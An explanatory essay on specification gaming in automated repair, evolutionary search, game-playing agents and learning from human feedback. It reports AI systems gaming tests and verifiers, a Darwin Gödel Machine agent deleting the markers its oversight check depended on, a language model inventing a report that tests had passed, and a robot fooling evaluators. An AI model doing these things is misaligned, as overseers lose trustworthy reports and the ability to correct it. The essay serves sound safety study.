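Weimer blames a mistake in shifting bits, which may have occurred in handling the number Unix returns when a program ends. If the program ends normally, that number is its exit code multiplied by 256, and an exit code of 0 means success. If the program crashes, the number is small and identifies the cause, such as 11 for an illegal use of memory. Software that divides the number by 256 and drops the remainder gets the right exit code for every normal exit, but it turns 11 into 0 and so treats the crash as a success.

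### What the GenProg team expected

The researchers used positive tests because they had foreseen that a repair might break something else. In the talk *Fixing software bugs in 10 minutes or less using evolutionary computation*, Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues say the purpose of these tests is to encode required functionality. Le Goues and colleagues illustrate the danger with a version of nullhttpd that survives the attack but returns nothing in response to any request. The five positive tests from the first day would have caught that version, but none of them covered an ordinary POST request.

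Schulte and colleagues warned in 2010 that a repair could damage any behaviour that no positive test covered, but added that this "has not been a problem in practice". This claim is hard to reconcile with the loss of POST requests, unless they meant only their work on assembly code or only experiments with adequate tests. In the later *Current Challenges in Automatic Software Repair*, the team considered poor tests more likely to cause lost functionality than new security holes.

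Weimer is most explicit about what the team did and did not foresee when describing infinite loops. The team had expected them in tests and handled them there, but had not expected them during compilation. Some language interpreters run an early version of themselves to build the final one, so a bad patch can hang the build before any test begins.

Weimer does not say whether the other exploits came as a surprise. In the 2013 talk, Weimer compares automated repair to a child who is told to get into the bath and objects that nobody mentioned washing. The comparison describes the whole class of exploits, but Weimer made it after the examples had been found. Robert Feldt, writing in a closely related field, had published a warning in 1998 that an evolutionary algorithm depends on an error-free scoring environment. That warning would have given the team reason to distrust their test software,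 but not to look for a misread exit code.

Weimer's advice is more specific than Feldt's. For each test, Weimer suggests asking whether it could be passed by an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes. Anyone can check by writing these three programs and running the tests on them. The empty program would have exposed the flaw in the sorting test, and the crashing program would have exposed the flaw in the PHP tests. None of the three would have exposed the flaw in the nullhttpd tests, because they would all have failed those tests by not serving a home page.

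### Language models as a source of mutations

In newer evolutionary systems, a large language model proposes the changes. GenProg could only rearrange statements already in the program, whereas a language model can write new code, so it makes useful changes far more often. It can also write exploits that GenProg could not have assembled. The people who built these systems could have learned the GenProg stories from Weimer's 2013 talk and the 2018 Lehman collection.

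In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster programs for graphics processors. A program's speed counted only if its results passed a correctness check. Sakana AI reported very large gains, but outside users who ran the published programs found at least one that was slower than the ordinary version. The company then published a correction acknowledging that the system had exploited the way the evaluation code handled memory, which in a number of cases had let programs avoid the correctness check. It said it had strengthened the evaluation.

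Evaluations of this kind can pass a program that does nothing. Suppose the evaluation first runs a trusted program to get the right answer, then frees the memory holding that answer and reuses it for the candidate's output. If nothing clears the memory in between, a candidate that does no work leaves the right answer in place, so it passes the check and is extremely fast. Running an empty program, the case Weimer asked about, would expose this fault in one run.

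### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its missing markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a closer test of whether the stories help. Jeff Clune, one of the paper's two senior authors, co-organised the Lehman collection, so at least one member of the team knew about the deleted answer files.

The system evolves coding agents, programs that use a language model to edit software. It starts with one agent. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, and that agent studies the records of its own failures, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The system then scores the new agent on programming tasks. Only the code around the language model evolves. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in Python software, compared with 20% for the first agent.

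Zhang and colleagues warned that changes made only to raise a benchmark score could introduce unintended behaviour, and that repeated self-modification could amplify it. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and kept every code change for review. They also tested whether the gains carried over to tasks not used in the selection. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, where the first agent had scored 14.2%. An agent that had only exploited a quirk of SWE-bench would not have improved on Polyglot.

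The exploit appeared in a separate experiment, in which the researchers tested whether the agents could evolve a fix for a fault in the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input included a long record of earlier work, the model sometimes wrote as if it had used its tools when it had not. In one case it wrote out a command to run some tests, followed by a made-up report that all six had passed, without running anything.

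To detect faked tool use, the researchers had the software add markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool. The model sometimes copied these markers when it imitated earlier records, so a marker in text the model had written itself was a sign of a fake. An agent could earn up to 1 point on each task for avoiding fakes, and up to 2 if it also used a tool every time it called the model. The final score was the average over three tasks.

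The researchers hid the checking functions from the agents while the agents rewrote themselves. They had found that objective hacking, their term for specification gaming, was more frequent when the agents could see these functions.

After 150 rounds, one agent had scored 1.67, the average of 2 points on two tasks and 1 on the third. Another had a perfect 2.0, but it had removed the code that added the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. With no markers in the record, the model had none to copy, and the check could no longer recognise a fake. Unlike Ofria's digital organisms, which had evaded a test by responding to its inputs, this agent removed the evidence that the test relied on.

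Zhang and colleagues identified the exploit themselves and reported it as an example of objective hacking. Their precautions made such behaviour rarer and left a record of the change, but did not prevent it. The precautions had a gap similar to the one in GenProg's virtual machine. They protected the function that looked for the markers but left the code that produced the markers where the agents could edit it. A separate program that recorded every real use of a tool would have closed this gap. In their discussion of safety, Zhang and colleagues suggest something similar, an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest.

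### Impossible scores in mathematics

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, also evolves programs with a language model. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems. A program called a verifier scores each candidate by the quality of the mathematical object it produces. They report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the set-up instead of genuine solutions.

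It affected the first problem they tried. The task was to find a function *f* that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, relative to the area under it. For a function that is never negative, the score is

score = (smallest overlap of *f* with a copy shifted by between 0 and 1) ÷ (area under *f*)²

Mathematicians had proved that no function can score more than 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the verifier estimated the areas numerically. Every time, the system eventually proposed a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate and received an impossibly high score.

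In an invented example, a function equals 1 along an interval of length 2, so its area is 2. Its smallest overlap, at a shift of 1, is 1, so its true score is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. Now suppose the verifier estimates the area from the function's height at 20 points, and the function has an extremely narrow dip to 0.1 at each of them. The true area is still almost 2, but the estimate is 0.2. If the verifier measures the overlap correctly, the score is 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25.

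Georgiev and colleagues write that the results "highlighted our inexperience". If they tried the problem again, they would allow only functions made of flat steps of a fixed width, a restriction that had worked well on similar problems. A verifier can calculate the area and the smallest overlap of such functions exactly. The area is the sum of the heights multiplied by the width. The overlap changes in a straight line between one whole-step shift and the next, so its smallest value must occur at a whole-step shift if a whole number of steps fits into a distance of 1.

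They also describe verifiers that leaked because they checked a condition only at selected points. A function that must be positive everywhere can pass such a check and still dip below zero between two points. A standard fix works when the function's slope has a known limit. If the slope never exceeds *L* and the points are a distance *h* apart, every place between them is within *h*/2 of a checked point, so the function can fall at most *Lh*/2 below its value at that point. Requiring a value greater than *Lh*/2 at every checked point therefore guarantees a positive function. With a slope limit of 10 and points 0.01 apart, the value at each point must exceed 0.05.

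On other problems, the team built this kind of margin into the verifier. One task was to arrange as many equal spheres as possible around a central one without overlaps. Computers store positions with limited precision, so tiny overlaps often remain. The researchers accepted an arrangement only if its total overlap was below about 10⁻²⁰, small enough that a mathematical argument could turn the arrangement into an exact solution. AlphaEvolve found room for 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. For a problem about overlapping triangles, the researchers calculated the areas with a geometry library and checked them by sampling.

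Georgiev and colleagues do not say that they expected cheating before they saw it. They could easily notice it because a score above 0.411 contradicted a theorem. The users who tested Sakana AI's programs had no such limit to check against, so they had to run and time the programs.

Later users of AlphaEvolve treat designing the verifier as part of the mathematician's work. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which applies the system to three problems, lists designing scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics" as the first task left to the mathematician. Feldt gave similarly general advice in 1998, and following such advice still means finding the weak points of each new verifier one at a time.

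## The Nintendo player that paused Tetris

Tom Murphy, a computer scientist, wanted a program that could play many games on the Nintendo Entertainment System, a home console from the 1980s, without anyone writing a score for each game. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes the program, which uses a short sample of a person's play to find values in the console's memory that tend to rise, then searches for button presses that raise them. In Tetris it played terribly, then paused the game just before losing and left it paused.

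Murphy presented the work at SIGBOVIK, an annual 1 April conference that features many spoof papers. The paper is full of jokes, but the experiments were real and he published the source code. He also describes the bugs and failed versions that most papers leave out, so the order of events is unusually clear.

### A score taken from a recording

The console has 2,048 bytes of general memory, and each byte holds a number from 0 to 255. Games usually keep each important fact in a fixed place. In Super Mario Bros., for example, one byte holds the number of lives. Murphy's first program, learnfun, records the whole memory 60 times a second while a person plays. It doesn't use the picture or the sound, and it is built on the assumption that winning always means some value in memory goes up.

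A single byte is often not enough. Super Mario Bros. numbers its levels in pairs, and after World 1-4 comes World 2-1, so the second number falls even though the player has advanced. Murphy therefore used lexicographic ordering, which compares the first numbers and looks at the second only if the first are equal:

(*w*₁, *l*₁) < (*w*₂, *l*₂) if *w*₁ < *w*₂, or if *w*₁ = *w*₂ and *l*₁ < *l*₂

This rule puts 2-1 above 1-4. Learnfun builds many such orderings from different parts of the recording, and some combine dozens of unrelated bytes. Each ordering serves as an objective function, a partial measure of how well the game is going.

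Learnfun then gives each ordering a weight. If *V* is how high the memory ranks under an ordering, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

weight = *V*(end of recording) − *V*(start of recording)

and a negative weight becomes zero. Murphy's ideal is an ordering that starts at its lowest value, ends at its highest and climbs steadily in between. A counter that simply goes up by one in every frame fits that description perfectly, although it rises just as fast when the player does nothing.

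### Searching by saving and restoring

The second program, playfun, plays the game in an emulator, software that imitates the console. The emulator can save the complete state of a game and return to it later, and the same button presses from the same state always give the same result. Playfun keeps 40 "futures", which are sequences of button presses between 50 and 800 frames long. It assembles most of them from ten-frame pieces of the person's own play, which Murphy calls motifs. It then repeats these steps:

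1. It takes the first ten frames of each future as a candidate for the next move.
2. For each candidate, it restores the saved game, plays the ten frames, and tries out all 40 futures from there.
3. It gives the candidate credit for the futures in which the objective functions rise.
4. It commits to the candidate with the most credit. It replaces the five worst futures with new ones and seven other poor ones with altered copies of the best.

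Each round can involve 1,600 trial continuations and yields a sixth of a second of play. Sixteen seconds of play took about an hour on a fast desktop computer.

Playfun tried a pause, compared the resulting memory with the alternatives, and went back to the saved game to carry out whichever option did best. People who retell the story often say, loosely, that the program learned to pause, and Vice's *This Computer Program Can Teach Itself to Beat Super Mario Bros* uses similar language in its title. Playfun does adjust how often it uses each motif, and it copies good futures with random changes, much as an evolutionary algorithm does, but practice did not give it a habit of pausing.

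### "Press no buttons"

Murphy ran into the problem of waiting while he was still developing the program on Super Mario Bros. To keep Mario alive, he had first judged each position by the worst of several random futures. But Mario can stay out of danger until the clock runs out by standing at the start of the level. So Murphy also gave each position credit for the best of some other random futures.

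In a later version, playfun sometimes got stuck waiting again. It increased the weight of a motif whenever the motif seemed to have led to progress, and "press no buttons" could gain so much weight that all the futures consisted of waiting. Murphy explains that waiting usually improved some of the objective functions a little, because the game's frame counters and its position in the music kept advancing. As playfun waited more, it gave waiting more weight, which left fewer futures that could have led to something better.

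Murphy set upper and lower limits on the weight of each motif. He also had some of the futures, five out of 40 in the published settings, ignore the weights. This kept some variety in the search, but he left the frame counters in playfun's score, so waiting still raised it.

Patashu, a member of a forum for speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, soon suggested going further. In *Bot that plays NES games by making numbers go higher*, Patashu proposed that the program detect which values rise regardless of how well it plays and gradually reduce their weight. But Patashu also noted that such a value might stop rising while the character is dying. The value would then be useful, and a recording with few deaths would not reveal this.

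### A long pause in Bubble Bobble

Murphy then tried other games with the settings he had tuned on Super Mario Bros. In Bubble Bobble, a small dinosaur called Bub traps monsters in bubbles and bursts them. Bub got further than Murphy had in the recording, but on the last life playfun began to pause the game whenever the situation looked bad. One pause lasted about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds of game time. Playfun then resumed the game and killed three monsters in quick succession.

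The program could pause Tetris because Murphy had to press START twice to get into the game, and the second press became part of the motifs. Super Mario Bros. needs only one press to begin, so its motifs probably did not include START. If so, the program could not have paused Super Mario Bros., the game Murphy used for tuning.

Pausing helped because the monsters stood still while the search went on. In a thousand frames, or 100 rounds, playfun replaced about 1,200 futures. Pausing also changed when each remaining future would resume the game, so the same button presses could have a different outcome. Murphy writes that paused states "probably look like modest progress", since values such as the position in the music continue to advance.

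### The pause in Tetris

In Tetris, the player steers falling pieces into rows, and each complete row disappears. Playfun spent the first several seconds going in and out of the menu, because START was among the motifs here too. Then it placed the pieces in a way Murphy calls worse than random, and it never completed a row. He suggests that it stacked them as fast as possible because each one earns a few points when it lands. Its play improved slightly as the pile neared the top, probably because some of the futures were long enough to reach the end of the game. It paused right before the next piece would have ended the game.

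Murphy does not say why pausing scored best in Tetris. But his graph of the game's objective functions includes what appear to be frame counters, which rise smoothly through the whole recording, including the menus. His explanation for Bubble Bobble therefore probably applies to Tetris too, provided that some of these values keep rising during a pause. Whether they do depends on how the programmers wrote the game. Data Crystal's *Super C (NES)/RAM map*, which documents another Nintendo game, lists two frame counters, one that stops when the player pauses and one that does not.

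An invented example shows how a small credit for waiting can decide the matter. Suppose 4 of the 40 futures contain a press of START, which pauses a running game or resumes a paused one. A future in which pieces keep landing earns 5 points, and one that stays paused earns 2 for the counters. A future in which the game ends earns nothing, because the score and other values fall back and playfun gives credit only for rises. If it adds up the credit from all 40 futures, the two choices compare as follows:

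| Next move | Early in the game | One piece from the end |
|---|---|---|
| Keep playing | 36 × 5 + 4 × 2 = 188 | 36 × 0 + 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Pause | 36 × 2 + 4 × 5 = 92 | 36 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 72 |

Early on, landing pieces earns more points than the counters do, so playfun keeps playing. At the end, only the futures in which the game is paused earn any points, and those points come from the counters. Without them, both choices in the last column would score zero, and the scores would not lead playfun to pause.

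The pause in Bubble Bobble ended because a lucky series of button presses could still save Bub. In Tetris, probably no series of presses could have prevented the loss. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris* explains that the game ends when the next piece has no room to appear. If the pile already covers that space and the current piece cannot complete a row, no combination of buttons will help.

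Playfun paused Tetris only because the memory values were worse after the game ended than during a pause. It has no rule about losing, although *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of exploits, describes it as pausing "to avoid losing", and Kotaku writes that it did so to prevent itself from ever losing. In other games, playfun wasted lives. Its Mario jumped into the first pit in World 1-3, and Murphy believes this was the best future available, since it set Mario back by only one screen and the objective functions did not include lives. Bub also wasted lives at first, because dying was a quick way to get back to the corner.

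### Mario's stomp from below

Playfun also exploited a bug in Super Mario Bros. Mario kills a Goomba, a small walking enemy, by landing on it. But the game counts any contact as a landing if Mario is moving downwards, even when the enemy is above him. In Murphy's example, Mario bounces off one Goomba and up towards the feet of another. His jump peaks just before they touch, so he is falling when they do, and the game counts the contact as a landing. The extra bounce carries him to a platform he would otherwise have missed.

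The pause was possible because the objective functions counted time as progress, whereas the stomp relied on a programming mistake in the game and would have helped under any sensible score. The stomp also got Mario further through the level, as Murphy wanted, and his introduction mentions bug exploitation as an example of impressive play. Whether the stomp counts as an exploit is debatable, as it is for box surfing in hide-and-seek and for trained agents that raise their scores through bugs in Atari games.

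Human players very likely knew the trick already. In Patashu's thread, another member called it the "reverse stomp" without explaining the term. TASVideos, which hosts the forum, describes the rule in its guide to the game. Hitting an enemy's underside takes exact timing, according to the guide, but Playfun could try the same jump many times from a saved game, so it needed neither the guide nor quick reactions. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists another bug that Playfun found in 2014, when it was about to lose an ice hockey game. One of the opposing players disappeared, and the game ended in a draw.

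### What surprised Murphy

Murphy says he was surprised that playfun worked on Bubble Bobble at all. In Super Mario Bros., moving right is nearly always progress, but Bubble Bobble takes place on single screens and offers few immediate rewards. He also had not known that Bub could shoot and burst monsters while facing away from them.

Murphy does not describe either pause as a surprise. He introduces the one in Bubble Bobble with the word "amusingly", and he calls the one in Tetris the program's only cleverness in that game, adding that "the only winning move is not to play". He says the program's bad play in Tetris was unsurprising. The tone of a comic paper is weak evidence of what its author felt, but elsewhere Murphy readily says when something astonished him. He was also writing while the experiments were still going on, so his memory of them had little time to become distorted.

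Murphy left what he called the start button problem unsolved. Removing START from the motifs would have prevented the pauses, but he disliked banning a button because he wanted one method that worked on every game. In a summary of a talk on the project, he says the method works on dozens of games without modification. He suggested letting playfun skip a turn so that it could look for better futures without pausing the game. That might have replaced the long pause in Bubble Bobble, but it would not have saved a game of Tetris that was already lost.

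Murphy had therefore already seen the program be rewarded for waiting before he ran either game. He knew that the frame counters and the music caused this, and he had limited how much one motif could dominate. The limit did not prevent pausing because a pause takes only one press of START. After that, the game ignores the direction and jump buttons, so almost any motif without START has the same effect as pressing no buttons.

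## The CoastRunners boat that never finished the race

The boat-racing game CoastRunners already awarded points, so OpenAI did not have to build a score as Murphy had for his Nintendo games. Its researchers trained an agent to collect the points, and the agent circled a lagoon instead of racing. Dario Amodei, one of the two people who reported this in December 2016, had co-written a paper six months earlier that described the same kind of failure and listed its causes. The case shows that a researcher can know a lot about a class of failure and still fail to foresee a specific form of it.

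### Three targets in a lagoon

The agent played CoastRunners, a browser game, through Universe, OpenAI's software for training agents on such games using the picture on the screen. In OpenAI's post about the boat, Jack Clark and Amodei explain that most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives players points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course.

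The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), an interview published the following July, Amodei adds that the targets also gave the boat a burst of speed. A player trying to win who hits more targets therefore scores higher and finishes sooner. In the lagoon, the extra speed only helped the boat get around the circle.

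Neither account explains how the researchers noticed. The score alone would probably not have alarmed them, since a successful agent might also score 20% above human players. AlphaEvolve's scores were recognizably impossible because they contradicted a theorem, but somebody had to watch the boat to see that it was not finishing the race.

Clark retold the story nearly nine years later in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), with some details changed. In this version, the boat circles in the centre of the course, around a single high-scoring barrel, and sets itself on fire so that it can run over the barrel again. In the 2016 account, the fires were accidents that did not stop the boat from scoring well, so the later version makes the behaviour sound more deliberate. Clark also recalls that Amodei said "I love this boat" when he found the behaviour, because it explained the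 safety problem.

### Points for circling and points for finishing

Clark and Amodei do not publish the game's point values, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose each target is worth 100 points. A good player finishes the race in 3 minutes and hits 45 targets, earning 4,500 points. In the lagoon, three targets reappear every 10 seconds, so a boat that circles at that pace earns 300 points per circle, or 1,800 points per minute. After 3 minutes it has 5,400 points, 20% more than the player who finished.

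The player's total then stops rising, while the circling boat keeps earning points. After 10 minutes the boat has 18,000 points, four times as many as the player. The real margin was only 20%, so something must have limited the length of the runs, or the lagoon must have yielded fewer points than in this example.

Adding a bonus for finishing looks like an easy repair, but it would not remove the circling. Suppose each run lasts 10 minutes, and ignore the time the boat needs to get in and out of the lagoon:

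| What the boat does | Points without a bonus | Points with a bonus of 1,000 for finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Races at once and finishes | 4,500 | 5,500 |
| Circles for 10 minutes | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Circles for 7 minutes, then races and finishes | 17,100 | 18,100 |

With the bonus, the best plan is to finish the race after seven minutes of circling. A larger bonus would not help, because the boat could still circle first and collect the bonus at the end. Awarding points for each target only once would work better, since the boat could then earn no more than 300 points in the lagoon, however long it stayed there.

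Amodei told Wiblin that the team could not change how the boat earned points, because the scoring rule was part of the game. The researchers could have trained the agent on another measure of progress, but they would have had to write it themselves, and Universe was supposed to make many existing games available. Clark and Amodei do not report a repaired version.

The game's score was the agent's whole reward, so there was no underlying reward for finishing the race that the 1999 shaping theorem could have protected. Krakovna and colleagues blur this in their 2020 post for DeepMind, where they call the points a shaping reward that changed the best policy.

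### What "Concrete Problems" had described

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that the designers of a machine learning system did not intend. They wanted to replace speculation about extremely powerful machines with problems that researchers could already study by experiment. One of their five problems was reward hacking, in which a clever, easy solution formally maximises the designer's objective but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent".

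"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its running example. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no messes, it may close its eyes. If it is rewarded for cleaning up messes, it may make new ones to clean up. The boat did something very similar to the latter, but it did not have to make new targets because the game kept putting them back.

Amodei and colleagues also cite real cases. In one, an evolutionary algorithm meant to design a circuit that kept time instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. They add that reinforcement learning agents had already exploited bugs in their environments, including glitches that let them win video games. They had therefore identified this kind of failure, and video games as a setting for it, before OpenAI encountered it.

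They list six ways in which reward hacking can arise:

| Cause | Example given by Amodei and colleagues | Does it fit the boat? |
|---|---|---|
| Partially observed goals | A robot rewarded for seeing no messes closes its eyes | No. The boat gained nothing by hiding part of the course from view. |
| Complicated systems | A player can run arbitrary code from within Super Mario | Hardly. The boat used the ordinary scoring rule, not a bug. |
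| Abstract rewards | A neural network that judges success gives absurdly high values to some inputs | No. The game awarded points by a fixed rule. |
| Goodhart's law | A robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies pours bleach down the drain | Yes |
| Feedback loops | Popular advertisements appear in larger type, which makes them more popular still | No. Hitting a target did not make the next one worth more. |
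| Environmental embedding | An agent tampers with the sensor that counts its score | No. The score was accurate. |

Amodei and colleagues state Goodhart's law as the claim that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They explain that a designer picks something that usually correlates with success, and the correlation breaks when an agent optimizes the measure strongly. Among people playing CoastRunners, a high score probably correlated with good racing, because nearly all of them were trying to finish, and a better driver would hit more targets and also arrive sooner. But this correlation depended on the players wanting to finish, and the agent began without any preference for finishing.

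The paper also describes remedies that someone could have tried on the boat. One is to cap the reward. In the invented game, a cap of 4,500 points would remove the extra points from circling, but the boat could reach the cap in two and a half minutes in the lagoon, half a minute sooner than by racing. Another is to combine several rewards, for instance by taking the lowest. If the researchers had measured the score and the distance covered, each as a share of what a finisher achieves, and used the smaller share as the reward, a boat in the lagoon would have earned almost nothing.

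### Why nobody checked the score

Clark and Amodei admit that they wrongly "assumed the score the player earned would reflect the informal goal" of finishing the race. Because of this assumption, they included the game in an internal benchmark of how well learning systems play racing games.

Amodei certainly still had reward hacking in mind. He explained it in an interview that the Future of Life Institute published on 31 August 2016, less than four months before the post (Conn, 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*). He said that there is often some way to cheat an objective, and that a cleaning robot, for example, might shovel the mess into a closet. He also said that he planned to study such problems in real systems at OpenAI, which he had recently joined.

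One likely reason for the oversight is that nobody at OpenAI had designed the scoring system. Amodei and colleagues had discussed objectives that a designer writes down, and writing a reward function at least gives the designer a chance to ask what could go wrong with it. The CoastRunners scoring came with a finished game that people could play without trouble. The game's developers had designed the scoring for players who wanted to race, just as the tests GenProg exploited were meant for programmers who wanted working software.

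Researchers were even less likely to check whether the score measured racing because the game was part of a benchmark. They use benchmarks to compare learning algorithms, so they focus on the algorithms and treat the games as equipment. But this benchmark was supposed to measure racing, so someone had to know whether the score did.

The researchers may also have seen reward hacking mainly as a future problem. Google Research's *Bringing Precision to AI Safety* (2016), which announced the paper, calls its five problems "minor issues today". Amodei and colleagues write that such problems may not occur in relatively simple systems, or that designers can correct them along the way without much harm. This is hard to reconcile with their remark that agents were already winning video games through glitches, but it does explain why they might not have made a routine inspection for a danger they knew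 about.

Amodei had expected a different kind of bad behaviour from the racing games in Universe. He told Wiblin that he had been excited to train an agent on one racing game and see how it behaved badly when moved to another. That would have been a failure to cope with unfamiliar conditions, which the 2016 paper treats as a separate problem. The boat went wrong in the game it had trained on. Amodei said this after the boat's behaviour was discovered, so it is weaker evidence than the August interview, but it fits the paper's distinction between the two problems.

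In the same interview, Amodei argued that in one sense nobody should be surprised by the boat, because circling was the correct way to get the most points. He thought the difficulty was that a small change in a reward can produce a big change in behaviour, and that a person can look at a reward and wrongly think they know what it means.

To predict the lagoon exploit, someone would have had to notice three targets close together, in a place with room to turn, that reappeared about as fast as a boat could circle back to them. But someone could have made a less detailed prediction that was still more specific than the general warning. Anyone who played for a few minutes and went back over the same water could have learned that targets reappear. From there, it is a short step to asking whether a boat could collect the same points repeatedly without advancing. The same question had come up with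 the bicycle in 1998. Knowing that the boat could do this would have been enough reason to distrust the score, even without finding the lagoon.

In the researchers' defence, checking every game in the benchmark would have taken someone's time, while the failure wasted only a training run. Amodei repeatedly argued for learning about safety from experiments instead of long chains of reasoning, and training the agent was one such experiment. There was also no standard procedure for testing a reward beforehand. Predicting reward hacking before training was still a research topic in October 2026, when *SimHack* (2026) studied it and cited the 2016 paper.

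### From a written score to human judgement

Clark and Amodei proposed three ways to avoid such failures. An agent could imitate people playing the game, since most people would try to finish. It could train on many racing games and infer that finishing is usually the goal. Or people could evaluate its behaviour. Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. They warned that these methods might also have faults.

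OpenAI and DeepMind published a system based on human feedback six months later. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* presents its advantage as removing the need for a person to specify the goal in advance. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a team that included Amodei, describe how it works. Three processes run side by side:

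1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of a predicted reward.
2. A person watches pairs of short clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
3. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to give higher rewards to the kind of behaviour that people pick.

If *R*(A) is the total reward that the network predicts for clip A, and *R*(B) the total for clip B, the system estimates the chance that a person will prefer A as

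*P*(A preferred) = exp *R*(A) ÷ (exp *R*(A) + exp *R*(B))

where exp is the exponential function. When the two totals are equal, the chance is 50%. When A's total is higher by 2, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the predictor so that these chances match people's actual choices as closely as possible. The published system also allows for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when the right choice is obvious.

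With this method, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The result most relevant to the boat comes from Enduro, an Atari driving game in which the player has to overtake other cars. Random driving rarely gets past a car, so an agent trained on the score learned slowly. People tended to prefer any clip that showed progress towards overtaking, and an agent trained on their choices did better than the one trained on the score.

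This supports Clark and Amodei's guess that feedback could have kept the boat on course, though the short clips might have been a problem. With the invented figure of 10 seconds per circle, a two-second clip would show only a fifth of a turn, which could pass for an ordinary bend. To tell the difference, the evaluator would have had to recognise the lagoon or see longer clips.

### What the team expected the agent to exploit

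Paul Christiano and colleagues expected an agent to exploit mistakes in the reward predictor. The 2016 paper, which Amodei and Christiano both helped write, had warned that learned rewards could contain such mistakes. It had also considered training a reward in advance and then holding it fixed, but noted that the reward could not then be corrected. In the 2017 system, people therefore kept comparing clips throughout training. If the agent found odd behaviour that the predictor overrated, people would see clips of it, and their choices would correct the predictor.

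To test this precaution, the team removed it in Pong, a simple video version of table tennis, and collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The predictor sometimes learned that losing a point was bad but not that winning one was good. The agent then kept the ball in play without trying to score and, like the boat, settled into a loop, repeating the same sequence of events in extremely long volleys. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to give feedback during training, not only beforehand.

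A learned reward is also harder to inspect than the boat's score. Anyone could have found out how CoastRunners awarded points by playing the game, but the reward predictor is a neural network with no readable list of rules. Clark says in the 2025 speech that there is no difference between the boat and a language model trained on a confusing reward that correlates with being helpful. He is right that both can go wrong through an imperfect measure, but he overlooks how much easier the boat's score is to check.

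### The hand that only appeared to grasp

The other failure came from the human evaluators. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera. The robot only appeared to be grasping the object, but the evaluators accepted this.

The illusion works because a flat picture contains little information about depth. Suppose, for illustration, that the object is 100 centimetres from the camera and the hand is 80 centimetres away on the same line of sight. The hand covers the object as it would in a real grasp. The hand looks 25% larger than it would at the object's distance, but an evaluator who has never seen it touch the object has nothing to compare it with.

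Under the formula, the illusion could be rewarded even if evaluators did not prefer it. If they could not tell it from a real grasp, they would choose each about half the time, and the predictor would learn to reward both equally. To earn that reward with a real grasp, the robot had to bring its fingers around the object and close them. For the illusion, it only had to move its hand to the right part of the picture, which random movements are much more likely to achieve. The training process did not need any representation of the evaluator or of deception, although OpenAI writes that such behaviour can "trick" evaluators.

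The team guarded against exploits by continuing to collect feedback, but that could not solve this problem. More comparisons correct a predictor that gets the evaluators' preferences wrong, whereas this one already predicted them well enough. The evaluators would keep making the same mistake as long as they saw the scene from the same angle.

The team added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. If evaluators could then recognise the real grasp and chose it 88 times out of 100, the predictor would learn to score it 2 points above the illusion, and the robot would earn more reward by closing the distance to the object.

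OpenAI does not state whether the team had expected the illusion. The post warns that the method is only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct, but this warning accompanies the example, so it may be a lesson from the experiment. There is better evidence of foresight from the year before. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues wrote that a robot might cover a mess with something it could not see through, and that a user's apparent happiness on seeing the office is only a convenient substitute for whether the office is clean. In the August interview, Amodei had said that a badly chosen objective could reward a robot for hiding things from others as well as from itself.

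At least two members of the 2017 team had therefore helped to describe the general problem of behaviour that only looks right to an observer. The team's published precautions dealt with errors in the learned reward, and they added the white lines in response to what the robot had done. They could have found this weakness before training by asking evaluators to tell apart a few posed pictures, some with the hand around the object and some with it in front.

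## The unknown bug in Q*bert

In February 2018, three researchers at the University of Freiburg described an agent that scored through programming errors in the Atari game Q\*bert, whereas the CoastRunners boat had scored under the ordinary rules of its game. Players already knew about one of the errors, but nobody seems to have described the other in the more than thirty years since the game's release.

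In Q\*bert, a small orange creature hops around a pyramid of cubes. Each cube changes colour when the creature lands on it, and the player finishes the level by changing them all. Enemies, including a purple snake called Coily, chase the creature.

### A method from the 1970s

The Freiburg team used an evolution strategy, a kind of evolutionary algorithm that keeps one current candidate instead of a population of survivors. Here the candidate was a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers. In each round, the algorithm makes 798 copies, adds different small random changes to each, and lets every copy play one game. It then ranks the copies by score and moves the current network towards the best 50:

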